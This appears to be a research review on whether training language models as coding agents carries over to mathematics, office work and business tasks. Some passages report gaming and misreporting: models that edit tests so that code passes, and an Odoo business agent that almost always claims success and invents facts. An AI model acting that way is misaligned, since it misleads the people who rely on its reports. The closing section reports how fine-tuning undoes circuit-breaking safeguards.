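DeepSWE in this table is a benchmark from the company Datacurve. Its tasks require new features in existing repositories, and the reference solutions add 668 lines on average. It is unrelated to the open model DeepSWE-Preview, which Together AI announced in *DeepSWE* (2025).

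SWE-Marathon is the furthest from the training tasks. The agent must build complete systems, such as a copy of an existing product, and has up to ten hours to do so. The trained model completed five of the 20 tasks, up from one before training.

Mehta and colleagues also read pairs of attempts at the same tasks to see what had changed. When the original model failed a DeepSWE task, it usually came close, passing a median of 86% of the required tests. In one task with 20 requirements, it built almost the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137.

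Another task was to write a program that decompresses Zstandard files, on a machine without the standard tool to test against. The trained model first wrote a compressor to create test files and check that its decompressor recovered the originals. No training task had involved compression, but the training tasks had also required the model to prove its work was correct without access to the answer.

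These examples come from tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed. They show how the trained model succeeded, but not how often it checks its work this way or whether it got worse at anything. The median length of an attempt, a better general statistic, fell from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3, so the extra checking did not make attempts longer overall.

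### How far to trust the gains

Mehta and colleagues trained one model once and ran it once on each of six benchmarks. On three of them, the confidence interval for the gain includes zero. Combining the results, with the two overlapping versions of Terminal-Bench counted as one, gives stronger evidence of improvement, with an average gain of 7 points and an interval from 3 to 11. The model almost certainly improved, but the size of the improvement on any one benchmark is uncertain.

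The "before" scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 come from other organisations, whose settings may have differed from Surge AI's. On DeepSWE, this made the gain look smaller, because the original model scored only 26.5% when Surge AI ran it. Surge AI did not run the original model on Terminal-Bench 2.1. With both benchmarks removed, the result would occur by chance about 2% of the time if the training had no effect.

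The claim about unfamiliar harnesses has weaker support than the overall gain. Only Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon used harnesses that differed from the one in training. One comparison depends on an outside baseline, and the other on a gain of four tasks out of 20. Both results are in the same direction as those of Wu and colleagues, in which a model that could already use both harnesses kept its gains in each.

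Surge AI sells training data, which gives it an interest in showing that a small number of expert-written tasks can improve a leading open model. Reassuringly, it collected the tasks before four of the six benchmarks came out, checked for overlap with all six, chose the final version of the model in advance, and reports every benchmark it ran. But the experiment has no comparison group, such as a second copy of Kimi trained on 1,700 ordinary tasks from pull requests, or on the same expert tasks with a pass-or-fail reward. A buyer therefore can't tell from the results whether the experts' work was worth paying for, or whether a cheaper set of tasks would have done as well.

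## Does coding training help with work that is not coding?

Coding training does not seem to reduce a model's general knowledge much, and models with this training often do better at mathematics. Its effect on autonomous work outside software is less clear. Models trained on terminal tasks have improved at other jobs they can do from a command line, such as editing spreadsheets. There is much less evidence that this training helps them deal with customers.

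Knowledge and autonomous action need separate tests because a model can know a great deal and still be a poor agent. An exam question needs one answer, but an agent changing a flight has to look up the booking, read the airline's rules, ask the customer for any missing information, and make the change without damaging other records. A mistake in an early step can ruin the steps that follow.

### Knowledge and mathematics

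The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* compares Qwen3-Coder-Next with its general sibling, Qwen3-Next, on nine tests that involve no programming:

| Test | Content | Qwen3-Next | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | School and university subjects | 87.87 | 87.73 | −0.14 |
| MMLU-Redux | Corrected version of MMLU | 91.14 | 91.18 | +0.04 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 80.89 | 80.52 | −0.37 |
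| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 73.54 | 74.49 | +0.95 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions in many disciplines | 58.70 | 57.45 | −1.25 |
| AIME24 | Competition mathematics | 82.92 | 89.01 | +6.09 |
| AIME25 | Competition mathematics | 69.64 | 83.07 | +13.43 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | Competition mathematics | 54.27 | 70.21 | +15.94 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | Competition mathematics | 68.07 | 75.57 | +7.50 |

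The coding model scores about as well as its sibling on tests of knowledge. The largest drop is just over one point, on SuperGPQA. The coding model is clearly better at mathematics, and the Qwen team concludes that skill at reasoning about code can transfer to mathematics.

Training on code may have raised the coding model's mathematics scores, but comparing the two models can't establish that. After the shared base, the coding model had a great deal of extra training on material that included repositories, mathematics websites and programming contests. It also included questions and answers that a larger Qwen model had written from web documents, making the questions progressively harder. Any of these could have raised the scores. To isolate the effect of code, the Qwen team would have needed a third model with the same amount of extra training on something else.

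The coding model is better at competition mathematics and has lost almost no factual knowledge. Someone choosing between the two models doesn't need to know why, but the cause matters for predicting whether the next coding variant will have the same advantage. The tests don't cover writing or conversation, for which Moonshot recommends its general model over Kimi K2.7 Code. A multiple-choice exam would not detect a decline in either.

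An older experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of software training. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to Meta's general model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using only software data. Each exercise contained an issue from GitHub and the full text of the relevant files. The model reasoned about the problem and wrote an edit in a single response. A program then compared the edit with the developers' own edit and gave a reward from 0 to 1 for similarity, or −1 if the format was wrong. For example, if both edits were 100 characters long and 80 characters matched in order, the reward would be 0.8.

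This training never ran the code, which reduced the compute it needed. But Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage a correct fix that looks different from the original one. The model also didn't explore or use tools during training, so it learned to reason about software but not to act as an agent.

For comparison, they made a second copy of the model by supervised fine-tuning. It imitated worked solutions based on the same pull requests, mixed with general coding and conversation data. They then tested all three models on five other kinds of task:

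| Task | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing functions (HumanEval+) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Using libraries (BigCodeBench-Hard, two versions) | 28.4 and 29.1 | 25.7 and 24.3 | 28.4 and 29.1 |
| Predicting a program's input (CRUXEval-I) | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics, strict answer format (MATH) | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
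| Mathematics, lenient answer format (MATH) | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.49 | 85.26 | 86.82 |

Reinforcement learning did not lower any of these scores. Wei and colleagues say it improved performance on all five kinds of task, but the scores for using libraries did not change. Three of the five kinds are also programming, so only mathematics and general knowledge test whether the training helps with other work.

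Most of the improvement in mathematics came from formatting. Strict scoring counts an answer only if the model introduces it in the required way, and only the model trained by reinforcement learning did so consistently. That model gained 10.5 points under strict scoring but 2.8 under lenient scoring, and the smaller figure is the better estimate of how much its mathematics improved.

The case against supervised fine-tuning also depends partly on formatting. Wei and colleagues report that fine-tuning lowered average performance. With the five kinds of task weighted equally, the average falls from 63.2 to 61.8 under strict scoring in mathematics, but rises from 64.7 to 65.4 under lenient scoring. Fine-tuning made the model worse at writing functions and using libraries, and the model trained with reinforcement learning did better on every test. But these results do not fully support the claim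 that supervised fine-tuning narrows a model while reinforcement learning broadens it.

This is the cleanest of the mathematics experiments, and it showed the smallest gain, so much of Qwen3-Coder-Next's 13-point advantage on AIME25 may come from something other than code. The comparison is rough, though, because Llama 3.3 is an older model and the tests differ.

### Agent work outside software

The Qwen team's agent tests all involve coding or the command line, so they don't show whether Qwen3-Coder-Next is better or worse than Qwen3-Next at other work, such as customer service. Two other developers have published such comparisons. Kimi K2.7 Code did better than K2.6 at using outside services, and Ornith-1.0-9B did slightly better than Qwen3.5-9B at web research, but both models' training is undisclosed and may have included practice at those tasks.

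An experiment with known training data is more informative. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small general model, to recover from its own mistakes at the command line. The model first attempted terminal tasks in virtual machines. Whenever it failed, they saved the machine's state, including any half-finished or damaged files. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, then continued from that state. Its input included the history of the attempt and the fact that it had failed, but not which tests it had failed.

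About 10,000 successful recoveries passed the filters. Around 6,000 became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the tasks behind the other 4,000 went into reinforcement learning. In each round, the model made 16 attempts at each of ten tasks, starting eight from a clean state and two from its own recent failures. The finished model, ReTerm-9B, scored 34.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 20.2%.

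They also ran four benchmarks that they describe as outside the training domain:

| Benchmark | Work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Aider Polyglot | Programming exercises | 17.3% | 20.4% |
| SpreadsheetBench Verified | Editing real spreadsheets | 37.8% | 48.8% |

Only the last of these is agent work outside software. Aider Polyglot is programming, and AIME problems each need one answer. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the 20-point gain on the 2025 edition is six more correct answers. Some of that gain could be luck, although the score also rose, by less, on the 2024 edition.

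The spreadsheet result is more relevant. The tasks are ordinary office work with complicated tables and formulas. But ReTerm's harness provides a Linux shell, so the model has to edit the workbook with commands or short scripts. File operations were also the largest category in its training data. The 11-point gain therefore shows that terminal training can help with office work the model can do by programming, but not that it would make the model better at clicking through an accounting program.

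That still covers a lot of work, since many business records are in files or databases that a script can read and change. Raoof and colleagues found gains on financial and medical-record tasks, which fits this pattern.

The source of ReTerm's improvement is uncertain because the model also learned from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general model that is good at mathematics and office tasks as well as code. It may have picked up broader habits from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's recoveries. Xie and colleagues measured each training stage's contribution only on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so we don't know which stage helped with spreadsheets.

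DeepSeek's results are the main evidence against broad transfer. In its comparison of two V3.2 models, covered earlier, training on search and code did not improve performance on customer-service tasks, while training on general tasks did. One likely reason is that coding tasks seldom include another person. A model that repairs a repository gets its instructions at the start and learns the rest from files and error messages. This gives it little practice for customer service, where an agent must find out what the customer wants and sometimes refuse it.

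Another recent project shows how similar the training for different kinds of work can be, but doesn't test transfer between them. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Universe RL*, built a system that connects any tool available through the Model Context Protocol to reinforcement learning. They used it to train OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b for three kinds of work, changing only the description of the tasks, the tools and the way of checking the result:

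| Training | Success rate at start | Success rate at end | Average response, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in repositories | about 11% | about 43% | 13,000 to 33,000 tokens |
| Answering hard questions from the web | about 22% | about 52% | under 3,000 to about 40,000 tokens |
| Using shopping, finance and other applications | about 48% | about 55% | 1,000 to over 5,000 tokens |

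After each training run, the model took more steps to investigate before it acted or answered. If this is one general habit, a model that learns it from fixing bugs should also be more thorough when it searches the web. But Luo and colleagues report each model's success on the kind of task it was trained on, and their main results don't include the bug-fixing model's score on web research. The modest gain with everyday applications suggests there was less to learn there, since the untrained model already succeeded almost half the time.

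### When training makes an agent worse at other tasks

Reinforcement learning on one kind of task can severely damage performance on others. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and four simulated environments, none of which involves software engineering. In WebShop, the agent looks for a product that matches a request. In Sokoban, a puzzle, it pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. In ALFWorld, it does household chores described in text, and in SciWorld, it does laboratory experiments.

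They trained the model in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. The results from two of those runs were:

| Training | Household chores | Shopping | Box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.8% | 34.4% | 12.5% |
| After training on shopping | 10.8% | 58.0% | 12.8% |
| After training on the box puzzle | 20.5% | 15.0% | 48.5% |

Training on shopping more than halved the success rate at household chores, and training on the puzzle more than halved the success rate at shopping. The original Llama model could barely shop, so Liu and colleagues had briefly trained it on shopping before the puzzle training. The puzzle training therefore eroded a skill the model had only just learned, which may be easier to lose than one it acquired in pretraining.

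Training in some environments damaged other skills less than training in others, and realism didn't explain the difference. Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, preserved other skills better than ALFWorld's realistic household chores. Liu and colleagues found that the pattern fit better with how much information the agent has to read at each step and how difficult the planning is. They measured the first by the length of the text and the second by the number of steps an attempt takes, counting a failure as the maximum of 50. Sokoban and SciWorld were fairly high on both. ALFWorld's descriptions were about half as long as those of the other environments, and WebShop needed the least planning.

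With only four environments, this could be a coincidence, so the researchers tested the first property directly. They added irrelevant text, such as a description of a wall's colour, to what the agent read during training, but left the task unchanged. In one version of the experiment, an agent trained on shopping with the added text succeeded at 25.8% of household chores, compared with 17.0% for an agent trained without it. It also did better at the puzzle and the laboratory tasks. Having to ignore irrelevant text seems to make the learned skill less dependent on the training environment.

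By these two measures, training on repository work ought to be relatively safe. The agent reads long files and test logs that are mostly irrelevant to the bug, and an attempt can take more than a hundred turns. But this is an extrapolation from shopping and puzzle tasks, since no agent in the study was trained on code.

Their results on earlier training are probably more useful to developers of coding models. They prepared a second starting model by supervised fine-tuning on examples from the shopping, household and laboratory environments, but not the puzzle. The fine-tuning helped the model keep the skills it covered. After training on the puzzle, the model's shopping score fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%, compared with a fall from 34.4% to 15.0% without the fine-tuning. But later training did more damage to the puzzle skill, which the fine-tuning had left out. After training on shopping,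 the puzzle score fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, whereas without the fine-tuning it had stayed about the same.

A coding model's other abilities may depend heavily on the data its developer trains it on before reinforcement learning. The non-code data in Cohere's fine-tuning of North Mini Code might protect some general skills. A model fine-tuned only on repositories could lose skills that the repositories didn't exercise. Liu and colleagues also found that letting the model reason step by step during reinforcement learning helped preserve its other skills, even when it didn't improve the skill being trained.

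These losses don't contradict ReTerm's gains, because Liu and colleagues trained an older, weaker model on one simple environment at a time, while ReTerm started with a more capable agent and trained it on tasks from nine domains. Within coding, too, the training collections that made a model worse at writing tests were the ones drawn from only about ten repositories. The variety of the training may therefore matter more than whether it involves software.

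### From office work to software

If coding and office work rely on some of the same skills, then office training should also improve coding. Surge AI, which ran the Kimi K2.7 Code experiment in the previous section, tested this in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) by training Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a general open-weight model, on 363 office tasks. The tasks involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web browsing and file management, and a successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns. None was a software engineering task, although some used a terminal.

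The model rarely completed these tasks at first, so they began with supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 good attempts by Kimi K2.6. Reinforcement learning followed on the same tasks. Each task had a list of criteria that a program could check in the final files and records, and the reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} \max(c, e) & \text{if } c < 0.5 \\ c & \text{if } c \geq 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the fraction of criteria the attempt met and $e$ is a score for effort. Each tool call added 0.05 to $e$, up to six calls. Finishing normally added 0.05, and so did using several different tools, for a maximum of 0.40. An attempt that met one criterion out of ten could therefore earn 0.40 instead of 0.10. This gave the model something to learn from on tasks where it would otherwise have scored close to zero, but it also meant that the training rewarded trying as well as succeeding.

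Mehta and colleagues report these results:

| Benchmark | Work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 reserved office tasks | Same kind as the training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks with many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairing repositories | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% |

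SWE-Bench Pro is the best test of transfer here. The gain on Terminal-Bench is only two or three tasks out of 89, and the training included terminal work. Toolathlon is not fully independent of the training, because the training tasks reused some of its tools.

On SWE-Bench Pro, the net gain is about 42 of the 731 tasks. In a companion paper, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) count 77 tasks that the original model failed and the trained model solved. A net gain of 42 means the trained model also failed about 35 tasks that the original had solved. If training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The improvement on this benchmark is therefore probably real, but office training did not simply add new abilities to the old ones. Surge AI trained the model only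 once, so we don't know whether a second run would produce a similar gain.

### Four shared behaviours

Ritchie and colleagues propose that long tasks in any field depend on the same four behaviours. They looked for these behaviours by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. Claude Opus 4.8 identified where each failed attempt went wrong, and the researchers checked its reports against the records.

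The first behaviour, called goal formation, is turning a broad task into the right next step. One office task was to calculate how often clicks on a homepage led to visits to a store. The original model divided clicks by visits and got rates above 100%, which it identified as odd but continued anyway. The trained model divided visits by clicks. In a software task, the original model rewrote a feature that the project already had, while the trained model found the existing code and used it.

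State construction means keeping an accurate picture of the situation. When the original model read a workbook with formulas, it treated them as missing data and discarded values it needed. The trained model reopened the file in a way that showed the calculated values. In a repository, the original model called a function incorrectly, and when its own test failed, it changed the test instead of the function.

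The third behaviour, goal stability, is remembering the original requirement while solving a smaller problem. One task was to plan a student's timetable using only second-year courses. The original model ruled out a first-year course but later added it to fix an overloaded term. It made a similar mistake with a parser that had to preserve certain characters. It wrote the code correctly, then found an outdated test that expected the old behaviour and changed the code to pass it.

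In two tasks, the original model checked its work but not the part that mattered. In a library task, it read part of a spreadsheet, saved a list of 44 books, and looked at that list to confirm that it was complete. The trained model compared two views of the whole workbook. After reorganising some code, the original model checked that the new functions existed, but not whether other files still called the old ones.

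These examples come only from tasks that the trained model solved and the original failed, so they can't show how common each behaviour is. Statistics from all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks are more representative. The share of attempts that ran a standard test program rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The model also reread less, and the average number of lines it added fell from 416 to 112. The large increase in testing might account for much of the improvement on its own. If so, a coding-agent variant that already tests its work would gain less from office training.

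Ritchie and colleagues say their causal explanation is a hypothesis. They did not vary the features of the tasks to see which ones mattered. The model could have copied good habits from Kimi K2.6, a capable coding model, or it could have just become more persistent. The effort reward directly encouraged persistence, and Surge AI did not train a version without it. Performance got worse when the model trained on the 363 tasks a second and third time.

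Even if office training is confirmed to improve coding, coding training may not improve office work. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had already learned a lot about programming before it saw any office tasks, so better working habits could have helped it use that knowledge. A model whose later training was all on code may lack practice in skills that office work requires, such as handling a customer. Office training raised the score on τ²-bench, a test of customer service, by about five points, while DeepSeek's search and code training did not raise it. The models and methods differed, but the two results suggest that broad office practice helps coding more than coding practice helps customer service.

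Surge AI sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in this result too, since office tasks are worth more if they also improve coding. Both papers state their limits openly, but neither compares the office tasks with an equal amount of software training. To make that comparison, researchers would need to train a second copy of the same Qwen model on 363 software tasks, with the same teacher and reward. Testing both copies on repositories and on the 40 reserved office tasks would show how much each kind of training helps with the other kind of work.

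## Can users turn a released coding model to other work?

Users can turn a coding model to other work by connecting the same weights to a different harness or by training the weights further. Most of the licences allow both. A new harness takes fewer resources than further training and works best for jobs the model can do by running programs.

### Why a shell is a general interface

A shell is a program that takes typed commands and starts other programs. A harness can give the model a shell as a single tool, and through it the model can use every program on the machine and install more. The model can read a spreadsheet by writing a short script, or use a web service by sending a request to its API, the interface the service provides for other programs. A designer could instead write a separate tool for each operation, such as finding or cancelling an order, but then the agent could do only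 what the designer had foreseen.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) describes two agents' attempts to order an iPad Pro through a company's internal catalogue. The agent with purpose-built tools found the iPad but had no tool for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket instead and failed the task. The agent with only a terminal at first sent badly formatted requests to addresses that didn't exist, but it read the error messages, wrote the request to a file, tried other addresses and placed the order. A coding agent practises this kind of recovery when it repairs code in a repository.

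*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested code as a general way for agents to act, when most still requested one tool at a time. Its method, CodeAct, has the model write a short Python program instead. For example, an agent comparing the price of a phone in five countries might need a price, an exchange rate and a tax rate for each. It could make 15 separate tool calls or write one program with a loop.

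The comparison of the two approaches used 82 tasks in web browsing, finance, travel planning, science and information processing. The best model, a version of GPT-4, completed 74.4% of them by writing code, 53.7% with requests in formatted text and 52.4% with requests in JSON. The often-quoted gain of "up to 20%" comes from this best case, but code also gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. The best open model completed only 13.4% with code and did slightly better with JSON. Open models of that period were too weak to benefit much from a general interface.

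Newer open models can use coding tools for other work. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave several models a shell, a file editor and a command for finishing, then asked them questions unrelated to software. One of the models was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a small version of Qwen3-Coder. With these tools, its mathematics score rose from 26.0 to 41.5, and its scores in physics, chemistry, biomedicine and following instructions rose by about four to six points each. Its score on questions about long documents fell slightly, but it used only an eighth as many tokens because it searched the files instead of reading everything.

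Cheng and colleagues also describe a chemistry question about the properties of some compounds identified by name. Nobody had given the model a chemistry tool, but it installed Java and a program that converts chemical names into molecular structures.

A shell doesn't help every model. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, got worse in four of the six subjects, and its mathematics score fell from 46.0 to 32.5. It took about twice as many turns as the stronger models and used files and calculations much less. Coding-agent training may have prepared Qwen3-Coder to use the shell well, but Qwen3-Coder is also far larger, so this comparison can't separate the effects of training and size.

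### Adding a browser and a search engine

Some work is awkward to do from a shell, such as using a website designed for people. Soni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, extended the OpenHands coding harness to cover more of this work. Their version, OpenHands-Versa, keeps the original coding tools and adds:

- a browser that shows the model a screenshot, with a labelled box around each button, link and text field, and keeps only the latest page in the model's input;
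- a search service that programs can query directly, because ordinary search engines often blocked the agent with CAPTCHAs;
- a file viewer that converts PDFs, slides and other formats into text;
- a reminder every ten steps to summarise progress and make a plan.

Soni and colleagues ran both harnesses with the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Benchmark | Work | OpenHands | OpenHands-Versa |
|---|---|---|---|
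| GAIA | Questions that need web research, files and calculation | 37.2% | 51.2% |
| The Agent Company | Office and technical jobs in a simulated software company | 26.3% | 30.9% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixing bugs in JavaScript software with a visual interface | 31.7% | 31.3% |

The new tools added 14 points on general research and made almost no difference to coding. On The Agent Company, the gain is 4.6 points with the model held fixed. The paper's summary gives 9.1 points because it compares OpenHands-Versa running Claude Sonnet 4 with an older OpenHands running Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

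A good harness doesn't make an agent reliable. Even with Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands-Versa fully completed only a third of the Agent Company tasks. It got stuck in loops on a file-sharing site, and when it had to copy a list of issues from one system to another, it stopped partway through. Changing only the search service raised its score on a practice set of GAIA questions from 57% to 64%.

All these results come from Claude models. Someone with an open-weight coding model can install the same harness, but not every model can use all of it. Qwen3-Coder-Next can't interpret screenshots, so it would have to rely on text descriptions of web pages. Devstral Small 2 and Kimi K2.7 Code accept images and could use all the tools.

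### A coding agent in a business

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) tested whether a coding agent could carry out a company's ordinary operations. They created a fictional business in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage sales, stock, manufacturing, purchasing and staff, and filled it with products, suppliers, prices and delivery times. The agent's only tool was a bash shell. It received login details for the database and basic examples of five kinds of record, but no full documentation, so it had to work out the rest by running code.

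Each of the 20 scenarios had a goal, several constraints and a set of company policies. In one scenario, one customer wants 40 ergonomic chairs within seven days for no more than $12,000, and another customer wants 30 within ten days for no more than $9,000. The company must make a gross margin of at least 25%, keep purchasing costs as low as possible and not raise its list price. Both budgets allow at most $300 a chair, so each chair can cost the company no more than $225. The agent also has to divide the existing stock between the two orders and decide what to manufacture.

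Afterwards, a program compared the database with the correct final state. It checked whether the agent had satisfied the constraints, found the best solution, followed the policies, and linked related records, such as a purchase and the sale it was for.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent reliably scored above 80% on ten easy scenarios, with jobs such as creating an order, choosing the cheapest supplier and issuing an invoice. Ivanov and colleagues then made the scenarios harder. At medium difficulty, the agent's plans were workable but cost more than necessary. On the hardest scenarios, which required at least five decisions under at least five constraints, its plans no longer satisfied the constraints. People would also struggle with some of these problems without a computer to do the calculations.

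GPT-5's business plans were at least as good as Claude's, but it made more mistakes carrying them out in Odoo and scored lower.

Ivanov and colleagues describe four kinds of failure:

- **Careless shortcuts in code.** One policy allowed the company to buy only from American vendors. Odoo has a field for each vendor's country, but the agent ignored it and wrote code that looked for words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst" in the vendor's name. A Canadian firm called Northern Timber would pass this test, and an Ohio firm called Smith Timber might not. The agent had understood the policy but enforced it with the wrong code.
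- **Invented facts.** The agent had to dispose of circuit boards damaged by condensation. It assumed that they must be in a fridge, searched for a fridge that didn't exist, found nothing and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away.
- **Forgotten rules.** A holiday policy required an employee's days off to be consecutive, but the agent split them up. In purchasing tasks, it sometimes looked up the information about margins and delivery times correctly, then ignored the rules about them.
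- **Overconfidence.** The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong.

The last failure helps explain why the others went uncorrected. When the agent misspells a field name, Odoo returns an error that the agent can fix, but Odoo accepts an order from a Canadian vendor without an error. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that coding training makes this worse by rewarding a model when its code runs and its tests pass, so the model learns to treat working code as a finished job. That is plausible, but they did not test it. A fair test would run a coding-agent variant and the general-purpose model from the same family on the same scenarios.

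Both models in the study are closed general models, so the results are evidence about using a shell to do business work, but only indirect evidence about open-weight coding models.

Bechard and colleagues had much better results with newer closed models. They gave agents a terminal, a browser or a ready-made collection of tools, and compared them on 729 tasks on three business platforms. Across four models, the terminal agents completed 73–79% of the tasks, the browser agents 69–80%, and those with ready-made tools 33–39%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a task cost an average of $0.56 through the terminal and $3.29 through the browser.

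Agents with ready-made tools scored low partly because of which tools they were given. On ServiceNow, they had 83 specialised tools and completed under a fifth of the tasks, because many tasks needed an operation that none of the tools provided. On ERPNext, they had seven flexible tools for reading and changing any kind of record, and completed more than half of the tasks.

The two studies are compatible because Bechard and colleagues' tasks ranged from simple lookups to changes with several steps, whereas Ivanov and colleagues kept adding constraints until the agent failed. A shell gives an agent access to business software, but the agent still has to make the right decision. A company reusing a coding agent this way could add its own checks, such as a program that rejects any order from a vendor outside the United States. That program would enforce the vendor policy but not the others.

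### Retraining the weights

A user can also train the model on the new kind of work. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter and needs a lot of memory. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. Most of a language model's parameters are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted model uses

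$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, is small. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Training changes only $B$ and $A$. Afterwards the user can add their product to $W$ permanently, or keep it in a separate file and switch between adapters for different jobs.

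Some developers also publish a base checkpoint, the model before instruction tuning, as Qwen did for Qwen3-Coder-Next. A base checkpoint has fewer tendencies to train away, such as favoring particular tool formats, but the user has to train it to follow instructions. Someone who only wants to add a new kind of task will usually find it easier to start with the instruction-tuned model.

The computing can be cheap. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens, sometimes with LoRA and sometimes by adjusting all the weights. They report that this took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost about $136 at a rental price of $4 per processor-hour. Very large models cost more to retrain, even with an adapter, because all the original weights still have to fit in memory, as they did when Surge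 AI retrained Kimi K2.7 Code.

Good training data may cost more than the computing, but a user may not need much of it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter general model Mistral 7B on 7,139 trajectories in which stronger models acted by writing code, mixed with about 69,000 ordinary conversations and reasoning examples. The resulting model scored 46.2% on simple web-page tasks not in the training data, compared with 0.5% for Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. Without the conversations, the model got worse at general tasks.

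The most direct evidence about a coding model comes from Cheng and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to retrain Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on tasks that involved no software engineering. The model had to answer questions about material such as encyclopedia articles, fiction, news or academic tests, which it received as files, often mixed with irrelevant files.

| Subject | No tools, before retraining | Shell, before retraining | Shell, after retraining |
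|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 41.5 | 42.7 |
| Physics | 23.9 | 28.9 | 29.3 |
| Chemistry | 48.7 | 54.0 | 56.7 |
| Biomedicine | 14.4 | 18.2 | 17.6 |
| Long documents | 24.6 | 23.9 | 36.1 |
| Following instructions | 34.7 | 40.3 | 38.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | – | 45.0 | 48.0 |

Retraining helped most with long documents, the work most similar to the training tasks. The other changes were small, and two were negative, so the claim of "consistent gains across domains" is too strong. But the model's coding score did not fall, which suggests that a user can add a new skill without losing the old one. In mathematics, just giving the model a shell had helped far more than retraining did.

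The choice of training tasks also matters. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of the small Qwen3-4B on software repairs and another on the document tasks. With a shell, the model's mathematics score rose from 32.5 to 36.5 after the software training and to 53.3 after the document training. Its chemistry score fell from 49.3 to 47.8 after the software training but rose to 63.3 after the document training. Like DeepSeek's comparison of two V3.2 models, this suggests that users who want help with non-coding work should train the model on non-coding tasks.

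### Can a developer make narrowness last?

Since users choose the harness, a developer who wants a model to stay narrow would have to leave out an ability that users can't easily add.

Releasing a completion-only model, with no training in using tools, would probably not hold back a determined user for long. In the Hybrid-Gym experiment, fine-tuning on a few thousand trajectories more than quadrupled a completion-era model's bug-fixing score. The model could already program, and the habits it lacked took little training to add.

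Small models aren't necessarily narrow either. Qwen3-4B at first explored its shell aimlessly and gained little from it. After Cheng and colleagues retrained it on documents, it needed an average of seven turns instead of 24 and did better with the shell than without it in most subjects. Users can therefore change which tasks a small model does, although it still can't do the hardest ones.

A specialized model that has never learned ordinary language would be much harder to repurpose. Protein language models, for example, learn from sequences of amino acids, and nobody could easily turn one into an office assistant. Developers can't make a coding agent this way because it has to understand bug reports, documentation and error messages.

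Developers could instead remove particular subjects from the training data, as developers of biology models already do. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, a genome model whose training data leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells.

Filtering a model's training data lasts longer than trying to remove knowledge afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, removing documents related to biological threats from the data for some of them. The stricter filter searched for suspicious terms and removed about 8% of pretraining documents, with no apparent loss of unrelated knowledge. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens,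 more than ten times as much training as models protected by methods applied after training could resist. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, but fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text soon undid it.

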